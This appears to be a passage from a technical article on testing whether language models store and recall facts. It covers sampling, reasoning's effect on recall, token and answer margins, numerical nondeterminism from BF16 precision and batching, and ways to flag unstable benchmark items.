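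Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is recalling them. Their argument is weakened because they define knowing a fact more strictly than encoding it. If a model independently passed each question with probability 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones, it would count as knowing 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, but as having encoded about 99% of both. The larger gain from reasoning is better evidence, since reasoning did little for facts that models hadn't encoded.

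The comparison between direct and reversed questions is fairer, because the model must answer two questions correctly in each direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The researchers infer that a model usually has the link in both directions but has trouble producing the answer in one of them.

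However, some of the multiple-choice success may come from clues in the options. For the question about which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule out that option without knowing anything about Paterson.

The researchers found no significant difference between article-like and everyday wording in any of 104 comparisons. These tests compared success rates over the whole benchmark, so wording may still matter for a particular fact. Rewording a question is therefore worth trying when none of its samples are correct.

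### Does the passage give the answer away?

If a passage reveals a fact, the storage test can't show that the model has stored it. The passages contain all the text before the answer, with a median length of 100 words. The Love and Money passage, for example, names the band's other three founders, its city and the year it formed.

Calderon and colleagues made sure the answer never appeared in the passage, and they had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess. Their instructions give the example of a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, which makes "South Africa" too obvious as the next words. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed the checks on difficulty and on whether only one answer would fit. They later discarded many more while writing the questions.

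The results for small models are also reassuring. Gemma 3 1B passed a storage test on only 14% of the facts, so few of the passages can make the answer obvious. But larger models are better at guessing, and having a language model judge which answers are guessable doesn't measure how often they are guessed. Passages about events after the model's training data ends could be used to measure this. If the model completed 10% of these correctly, it would also be expected to guess about 10% of the facts it had never stored.

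Even when the model isn't guessing, completing a passage correctly may show only that it has memorised a sentence from Wikipedia, which is little help to a user who asks about the fact in any other way.

### Why eight responses

The researchers drew eight responses per question because a single response is noisy, token probabilities are unavailable for most commercial models, and repeated responses show whether a model is right consistently or only occasionally. They also tested how much the results would change if they drew different responses. With eight responses, the 90% interval for the share of facts scoring above 0.5 was less than one percentage point wide for every task.

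That precision comes from averaging over 2,150 facts and doesn't apply to any one of them. If a model's true correct rate on a question is 0.6, it will get at least five of eight responses right only 59% of the time. If its true rate is 0.6 on all four recall questions, it will pass all four only about 12% of the time, even though it should pass every one. Someone investigating a single fact should draw at least 30 responses per question.

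### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning clearly helps with problems that take several steps, but it is less clear why it should help a model recall the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, since there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the latter limited to the four hard-to-guess kinds of question in *Inside-Out*.

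They drew 100 answers per question in each mode and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With n samples, c of them correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@10 is 0.19.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, pass@k with and without reasoning should have converged as k grew. The researchers conclude that reasoning produces correct answers that the models would practically never give without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, though there were fewer than 100 multi-step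 questions.

Whether an answer counts as "out of reach" depends partly on the sampling settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was sampled with a top-p of 0.95 in both modes. Qwen3 32B was sampled with a top-p of 0.95 with reasoning but only 0.8 without it, so some of its apparent gain from reasoning may come from the stricter cut-off in the non-reasoning mode. Sampling both modes without truncation would show how much of the gain is due to this difference.

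#### Extra computation

Reasoning may help by giving the model more computation, since each token takes another pass through the network, whatever its content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

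Repeating "Let me think." gave better results than writing it once, so the length of the filler mattered, and the improvement didn't come only from switching on the model's reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

For example, the model answered 2019 to the question about Pennington when it didn't reason first. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. It also answered correctly with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

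#### Recalling related facts

The other explanation is that the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or gave its answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. As a control, they used a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length.

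The facts worked much better than the filler and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. They still beat the filler when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When given the filler, it named the seventh king.

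Which of the two explanations matters more seems to depend on the measure. With full reasoning, accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, for slightly smaller sets of questions. Filler text alone therefore provided most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Real reasoning has a clearer advantage when the model gets many attempts.

#### Invented facts

A model can also make up facts in its reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a model that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, answers were correct 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

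Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared the two groups within each question, plotting accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two accuracies rose at the same rate. The researchers take these slopes as evidence that false facts lower accuracy.

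However, random error in the horizontal values also flattens a fitted line. Suppose true accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each horizontal value comes from ten pieces of reasoning. The slope would be about 0.85 even if false facts did no harm. Ten was the minimum and many questions had more, so the real bias is probably smaller, but the slopes are still weaker evidence of harm than they seem.

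Keeping only reasoning whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering is more useful for training than for answering questions, since anyone who can search the web to check the intermediate facts could search for the answer instead.

Reasoning can also make a model wrong on questions it answers correctly without reasoning, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports for TriviaQA. Experimenters should therefore report the correct rate both with and without reasoning, rather than assume reasoning raises it.

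### Training models to recall

Companies train models to reason mostly on mathematics and programming problems, which may not teach them to recall facts well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy with reasoning to 61.2%. The same phrase slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems for three of the four models tested.

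They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, rewarding correct final answers without judging the reasoning. These are its scores on questions it hadn't trained on, in percent:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The scores allow for extra words around the answer. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, so the model also learned to give its answers in the expected form. The reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and didn't look consistently better. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. The gain on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant, so this training seems to do little for the most obscure facts.

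Training can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three small models for correct direct answers and removed test questions about facts in the training data. Before training, they had drawn 128 answers to each test question. On the questions from Natural Questions where none of those answers was correct, the trained models' greedy answers were correct 6 to 13% of the time.

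This is good evidence that zero successes don't prove a fact is absent. Some of these answers were probably too rare to appear in 128 draws. Others may be lucky guesses, since training can also make a model better at choosing plausible answers. Training changes the model, just as replacing an activation does, so the new answers don't show that the original model could have produced them.

### Supplying the start of the answer

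The first token of the gold answer is a smaller hint than a whole passage. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) placed this token at the start of the response and let 16 open models continue. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so that the hint was never the whole answer. On English questions, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

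The hint also narrows the possible answers. Anyone given "Punta" as the start of a town's name in Belize has a good chance of guessing Punta Gorda. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that led to the same type of answer and had the same probability beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, so they had some information about the answer beyond what the token revealed. Reasoning also let the model correct most of the errors that the hint corrected.

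Without the gold answer, the models rarely found the right start to an answer. Having them try different first characters hardly improved accuracy, because they ranked their own wrong answers higher.

### An order for the tests

When all 30 samples are wrong, it makes sense to begin with the tests that give the model the least help.

1. Read the rejected answers and check the gold answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but failed by exact match afterwards. In 77% of cases, the problem was the answer's format or length. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the answers.
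2. Ask the question in five new wordings that add no hints, with 30 samples each.
3. Return to the original wording and draw 30 samples with reasoning on.
4. Turn reasoning off and give the model a passage that stops just before the answer.
5. Supply the first token or a list of options. If the model's activations are available, a probe can also score the gold answer.

Trying many prompts makes it more likely that one will produce a correct answer by chance. Any success therefore needs confirming with 30 fresh samples of the same prompt, and the rate of correct answers among them should be well above what guessing would give.

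| What first produces the answer | What one can say | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | The correct rate was not zero | A judge that is now too lenient |
| A new wording | The model can recall the fact, but not from the original question | A hint in the new wording |
| Reasoning | The model can reach the answer with more computation | Inference from other facts |
| The passage | The model has probably stored the fact | A passage that makes the answer guessable |
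| The first token or a list | The model can recognise or complete the answer | Information in the hint itself |
| Nothing | These tests found no sign of the fact | A fact that only other prompts or further training would bring out |

If reasoning succeeds, the passage test is still worth running. A model that completes the passage without reasoning has probably stored the fact, so it more likely recalled the answer than inferred it.

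Suppose a model never names Love and Money in 30 answers to the reversed question about Bobby Paterson, or in 150 answers to new wordings. With reasoning on, it names the band 21 times out of 30, and 20 times in a fresh set. Without reasoning, it completes the Wikipedia passage in 27 of 30 attempts. Then the model has very probably stored the fact, and it can usually recall the band if it reasons first. But it will almost always get the question wrong in a product that turns reasoning off to save money.

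## Measuring the margin between the top two answers

In the earlier example, 30 samples gave Belmopan 14 times and Punta Gorda 12 times. These counts are too close to show which answer the model is more likely to give. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities can directly measure the gap between the two answers, called the margin. There are three common ways to define it.

### Three margins

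The token margin compares the two most probable tokens at one position:

m = log p₁ − log p₂

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A margin of 1 nat means the leading token is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. At T = 1, the token margin also equals the difference between the two raw scores, z₁ − z₂, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Studies of numerical error usually report the margin as this difference.

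The answer margin is the same difference for two whole answers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) uses it for multiple-choice questions about images, subtracting the log-probability of the most probable other option from that of the chosen option. For free text, *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the two most probable strings, and estimates it from the most probable strings among K samples. This can mislead on factual questions, because the top two strings may mean the same thing. In the earlier example with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, the top two strings differ by only 0.22 nats before squaring, but the margin between Paris, at 0.9 in total, and London is 2.2 nats.

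The vote margin is the difference between two answers' shares of K samples. For Belmopan and Punta Gorda it is 2/30, or 0.07.

| Margin | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Two tokens at one position | The probabilities of the top two tokens |
| Answer | Two whole answers | The probability of every token in both, for each common phrasing |
| Vote | Two answers' shares of K samples | Only the text of the samples |

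Vote counts can also give an estimate of the margin in nats. If two answers appear n₁ and n₂ times at T = 1, the estimate is log(n₁/n₂), with a standard error of about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For 14 and 12 votes, the estimate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.39, so even the sign is uncertain. When all 30 samples agree, the estimate is infinite. The upper bound of 0.095 for an answer that never appears in 30 samples then implies a margin of at least 2.3 nats, but the samples can't show whether it is 3 or 10.

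Some researchers subtract probabilities instead of logarithms. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) keeps only questions on which the chosen option leads by at least 0.10, because small numerical differences between processors had changed the answer when options were nearly tied. A lead of 0.10 is a log difference of 0.20 nats if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but 4.6 nats if they are 0.101 and 0.001.

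### When only a few probabilities are available

Many hosted services return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens at each position. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used the top five to measure the margin between the two most probable option letters on multiple-choice science questions. The margin was exact if at least two letters were among the five, because any missing letter had to be less probable than those returned.

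If only one option letter appeared, the data gave a lower bound on the margin. Suppose C has a log-probability of −0.01, and the other four entries are not option letters, with the lowest at −9.21. Every other letter must be at or below −9.21, so the margin is at least 9.2 nats. Bahuguna recorded such cases as bounds. Treating them as exact values would have understated the margin where the model was most certain. Of 12,672 samples, 12,344 gave an exact margin, 261 gave a bound and 67 gave neither.

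*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) instead rescales the top few probabilities so that they sum to one. This doesn't affect the margin, because it divides both probabilities by the same number. Temperature does affect it, so if a service reports probabilities after applying a temperature T, the experimenter has to multiply the margin by T to recover its value at T = 1.

### From margin to sampling frequency

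Suppose a question has only two possible answers, each one token long, and the model answers without reasoning. The temperature formula gives the leading answer a probability of

p₁ = exp(z₁/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z₁/T) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

| Token margin | Leader's share at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 | Chance that 30 samples at T = 1 all agree |
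|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 52% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% | 2% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 58% |

In this simple case, margin and agreement give the same information, apart from sampling error. The model has to process the question only once to give the margin, so there is no need to draw 30 samples.

With more than two answers, the formula gives only an upper limit on the leader's probability, because the margin fixes the ratio of the top two probabilities but not their sizes. If the leader has probability 0.30, the runner-up has 0.03 and many other answers share the rest, the margin is 2.3 nats. The formula gives 91%, but the leader will appear in only 30% of samples.

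### A case where the token margin misleads

The link also fails when answers have several tokens or several phrasings. These probabilities could have produced the votes for Belmopan and Punta Gorda:

| First token | Probability | Final answer, given that start |
|---|---|---|
| "Bel" | 0.45 | Belmopan 0.8, Belize City 0.2 |
| "The" | 0.30 | Punta Gorda 0.6, Belmopan 0.3, other towns 0.1 |
| "Punta" | 0.25 | Punta Gorda 1.0 |

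The margin at the first token is log(0.45/0.30), or 0.41 nats, which gives a predicted share of 60% for Belmopan. But the runner-up is "The", which can begin a sentence naming either town. Comparing "Bel" with "Punta" instead gives 0.59 nats and a predicted share of 64%, which is even further from the true share.

The total for Belmopan is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the total for Punta Gorda is 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.43. The answer margin is only 0.05 nats, and 30 samples would contain about 13 or 14 Belmopans, 13 Punta Gordas and 3 or 4 other towns. The votes describe the model better here than its first-token margin does.

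Temperature and prompt wording also affect how often samples agree, so the agreement rate alone does not give the margin. A margin of 2 nats gives 98% agreement at T = 0.5, which someone assuming T = 1 would read as a margin of about 4. If one wording favours Belmopan by 2 nats and another favours Punta Gorda by 2, samples spread evenly over both wordings will split 50 to 50, although each wording alone gives 88% agreement.

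The margin measured on one wording of a question can help predict how the model will answer other wordings. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model first answered correctly. The margin between the correct option and the highest-scoring wrong one predicted whether the model would answer a rewritten question wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.869.

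### Which token to measure

On multiple-choice tests, researchers have often used only the first token of a reply, which is the easiest to measure. But assistant models may open with a phrase such as "Sure" instead of an option letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often disagree with the answer the model then writes. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by first-token probabilities and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. Mistral 7B's scores were almost equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%.

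A large margin at the first token may show only that the model usually opens its answers the same way. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school math problems. A token with that probability leads the next most likely one by at least 5.3 nats. Yet forcing the model to begin with less likely tokens barely changed how often it solved the problems.

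A better position is the first token at which two answers differ. "1 October 1998" and "1 September 1998" both begin with "1", so the useful margin is at the month. If answers a and b first differ at token d, their log-probabilities differ by

[log p(a_d) − log p(b_d)] + [log p(rest of a) − log p(rest of b)]

The first bracket is the margin at the point where the answers diverge. The second is close to zero if the model is nearly certain of the rest of each answer, as it would be with the year here. The second bracket matters more for "Belmopan" and "Punta Gorda", where it reduces the gap between the two strings from 0.59 nats to 0.36. The experimenter still has to add the probabilities of each answer's other phrasings.

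When a model reasons before answering, the margin at its final answer reflects only the reasoning it has just written, not other reasoning it could have written. Suppose the reasoning reaches one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model always states its conclusion with a margin of 10 nats. Every sample then has a large margin, although agreement is only 0.6. Bahuguna found large margins even on answers that disagreed with the majority.

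For short factual answers, it makes sense to put worked examples in the prompt so that the reply begins with the answer, and then compute the answer margin between the top two candidates. For a model that reasons before answering, the vote margin is the better measure of how its answers split.

### Why near-ties make greedy answers unstable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0078, because the total, 1.0043, is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

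A model's scores come from a very large number of such additions. Their order can depend on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch, the group of requests that the hardware processes together. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that hosted models give different answers to the same request mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies.

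These errors change a greedy answer only if they reverse the order of the top tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. If the leader's score changes by Δ₁ and a rival's by Δᵥ, the rival overtakes when

Δᵥ − Δ₁ > z₁ − zᵥ

If no score moves by more than ε, a margin above 2ε is therefore safe.

In BF16, ε can be sizeable, because neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs of the same prompt, and that single step reversed the top two tokens. A margin of 0.125 nats is a 53% to 47% split, so greedy decoding can't reliably choose between two answers that close.

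Sampling is much less sensitive than greedy decoding to small shifts in the margin. With two answers at T = 1, a shift of 0.125 nats changes the leader's share by at most about 3 percentage points, but it can change which answer greedy decoding returns.

### How much numerical precision matters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on greedy decoding. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They ran each setup in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16) and in FP32 (a 32-bit format with much finer steps than either). The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points across the 12 setups, of accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems).

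| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two models write long reasoning, so an early change has more chances to alter the result. One problem is worth 3.3 points on this test, so the 9.15 amounts to less than three problems. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the BF16 figures were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The text was far less stable than the scores. For the first model, over 90% of the MATH500 responses diverged at some point between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

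In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but the two were practically tied in another. In the first run they were 0.125 nats apart, which is exactly the gap between adjacent BF16 values for scores between 16 and 32.

Yuan and colleagues recommend either using FP32 for greedy decoding or averaging many samples. They warn that numerical error affects sampled scores too, but the effect appears small in their results. With 64 samples per AIME problem, accuracy varied between setups by less than 0.9 points in every format, while random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points.

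Du and colleagues compared the BF16 and FP16 number formats on the same hardware. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 math responses differed. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the responses first diverged. For a larger Qwen model, 19 of 100 problems changed between right and wrong, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so total accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. For a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems, only 2% changed.

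### Batch effects

A change in the batch rarely alters any particular token. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the responses had diverged. For the four ordinary assistant models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500 was 0.48%. If every token carries that same risk, a two-token answer has about a 1% chance of changing and a 300-token response about 76%. Short factual answers are therefore much less likely to change than long reasoning, unless their margins are tiny.

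In November 2026, Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a software function, and two of the calls changed when the batch changed. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, from the same month, describes a method that made 150-token outputs repeatable at a fixed batch size, but about 39% of the outputs still differed when the batch size changed. Getting the same text from repeated greedy runs with the same settings therefore doesn't show that the answer is stable.

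Changes to a response's text often leave its answer the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, studied prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computation when prompts begin the same way. Turning it on changed the text of 34 to 47% of responses to school math problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy barely changed, but 1.1 to 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong.

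Software can remove batch effects, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier method from Thinking Machines Lab. Qi and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 1% relative to ordinary batching when they give each protected request a fixed amount of space in the batch, but their guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same. A repeatable answer may still have a margin close to zero, so measuring the margin is still necessary with all of these methods.

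### Training a model to have wider margins

Another approach is to train the model so that near-ties are less common. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, first measured which next-token choices change with batching. In a small Qwen model running in FP16, batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices. All 62 had margins below 0.05, while only 4.3% of all choices had margins that small.

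They then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × max(0, m* − m)

Here m is the model's token margin, m* is the target margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero once the margin reaches the target. The target is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured numerical changes, because the top token's score could fall by that percentile value while the runner-up's rose by as much.

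The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K with the same training plus the penalty.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed by batching | 197 | 128 |
| Responses that diverged | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Median margin where tokens changed | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The penalty made near-ties less common but didn't remove them, and the hardware errors stayed the same size. The remaining changes therefore occurred at the same typical margin as before. The penalty didn't help on programming problems.

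The penalty widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, even if that token is wrong. Accuracy fell while the smallest margins grew, so a wider margin after this training is not evidence that the model knows more. The same training on factual questions could raise agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones.

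## Combining agreement and margin to flag unstable items

When a model answers directly in one token and has only two possible answers, agreement and margin flag the same items as unstable. Measuring both is useful only if they can differ, which happens when an answer can be phrased in several ways, there are few samples, or the model reasons before answering.

### Four combinations

| Agreement | Margin | Likely causes | Next check |
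|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Knowledge, a repeated error or a default guess | Compare the answer with an outside source |
| High | Small | Two phrasings of one answer, too few samples, or a low temperature | Group the phrasings, then draw more samples at T = 1 |
| Low | Large | Reasoning that reaches different conclusions, a margin taken at the wrong token, or many weak rivals | Find where the samples diverge, and rely on the votes |
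| Low | Small | Two close candidates, or guessing | Draw more samples and reword the question |

When agreement is high but the margin is small, the item may be a near-tie that a small sample missed. For example, a margin of 0.85 nats between two answers gives the leader a 70% share at T = 1, but about a quarter of eight-sample sets will contain the leading answer seven or eight times.

Low agreement with a large margin is possible even without reasoning, if the leading answer is well ahead of each of many weak rivals.

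An item can also be fragile when both measures are high. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes answers with agreement above 0.8 that scored poorly on consistency across neighbouring questions, and attributes this to rote memorisation. Items with low neighbour consistency tended to concern obscure facts. For these items, asking about related facts is a better check than drawing more samples.

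### Five invented items

The items below are invented. Each has 30 samples at T = 1 and a margin measured at the first token of the answer. For the puzzle, where the model reasons before answering, the margin is the median over the 30 samples. The cut-offs are 0.8 for agreement and 2 nats for the margin.

| Question | Samples | Margin | Agreement / margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra 30 | 8.0 | High / large | Not flagged |
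| Largest desert | Sahara 29, Antarctica 1 | 3.5 | High / large | Not flagged, but wrong |
| Author of *The Origin of Species* | Darwin 30 | 0.1 | High / small | Flagged, then cleared |
| Capital of Toledo District | Belmopan 14, Punta Gorda 12, others 4 | 0.4 | Low / small | Flagged as a split item |
| A seating puzzle, with reasoning | "12" 18, "15" 12 | 15.0 | Low / large | Flagged as unstable |

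The flag detects only unstable answers, so it does not mark the desert question, where the wrong answer is stable. A user who wants to catch errors also needs the outside check.

For the Darwin question, the top two tokens are "Charles" at 0.50 and "Darwin" at 0.45. Both lead to the same answer, so the small margin is between two phrasings and the experimenter can clear the item. Computing the answer margin from the start would have avoided the flag.

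The puzzle has the largest margin in the table but is still unstable, which can happen when a model reasons before answering. The best evidence that real models behave this way comes from a study of hard science questions.

### Large margins on answers that disagree

Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at T = 0.7 from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The models wrote out their reasoning and then chose one of four letters. Voting, which takes the most common of the 64 answers, was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it helped a lot on some of the other questions.

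These percentages sound worse than they are, because they mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. The 64-sample vote was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and voting lowers accuracy on almost any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, unless the right answer never appears. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time.

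The results by agreement are more useful for flagging. The table shows how often the most common answer was right.

| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: right | Llama: questions | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

High agreement went with somewhat higher accuracy for Qwen, but not for Llama. Llama's highest-agreement group appears less accurate than its other groups, but it has only 35 questions, and the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 16% to 45%. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little knowledge for its agreement to reflect.

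Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to vote. If at least six of the first eight samples gave the same answer, the rule returned it. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. For Qwen, this scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always voting, and used 37% fewer samples. The paper leaves the lack of an accuracy gain as an open problem. The rule itself is surely part of the explanation, because when six of eight samples match, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer.

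#### The margin result

To test the margin between option letters, Bahuguna sampled Qwen again, 64 times per question. He fixed the predictions and thresholds in advance and tested them on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used. Samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of these samples had margins above 10 nats.

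The proposed explanation is that each chain of reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes the letter. Once the model has argued for option C, it will almost certainly write the letter C, whether or not the argument is sound. Samples vary because the model writes different arguments. The experiment measured only the large margins, so the earlier commitment is an inference. Bahuguna cites later work that partly supports it. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, but not in the other nine, token-level uncertainty stopped helping to detect failures after some point in the reasoning.

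Averaging uncertainty over the whole response doesn't solve the problem. The responses were about 600 tokens long on average, and only one token was the answer. In a subsample, the mean entropy per token was 0.2232 nats with the answer token included and 0.2237 without it, so the average almost entirely reflected the wording of the reasoning.

#### Between questions and within them

The margin carried some information about correctness. Across all questions, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats, a difference of 0.059 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.099). But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the average difference was −0.014 (−0.050 to 0.021).

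Both results can hold if margins are larger on easy questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90 of 100 samples and a hard one in 10 of 100. Suppose also that 90% of samples on the easy question and 70% on the hard one have large margins, and that these rates are the same for right and wrong samples. Across both questions, 88% of right samples and 72% of wrong ones then have large margins, even though the margin can't separate right from wrong on either question.

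Flagging unstable items involves comparing questions, so the relevant difference in margin is the one pooled across questions, which is small. Choosing between two disagreeing samples requires a difference within the same question, and this margin didn't show one. If a model reasons before answering, an item whose samples disagree should stay flagged even when the margin on the final answer is large.

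The evidence is limited because both models are small, both tests used one set of multiple-choice questions, and the margin result comes from Qwen alone. Bahuguna tried to repeat it on a second model, but 29% of the responses hit the length limit, and the paper doesn't count the attempt. The study also didn't test any rule based on margins, so a rule that used only extreme margins, or combined them with agreement, might still work.

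### Confidence that helps within a question

Other measures of confidence do better at comparing samples of one question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, gave each sample a weight in the vote based on the model's confidence in it. If sample i has answer aᵢ and confidence cᵢ, the score of an answer a is

score(a) = Σ exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T), where the first sum covers the samples with aᵢ = a

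T controls how strongly confidence affects the vote, and a very high T gives an ordinary vote. The tests covered nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, and four reasoning benchmarks.

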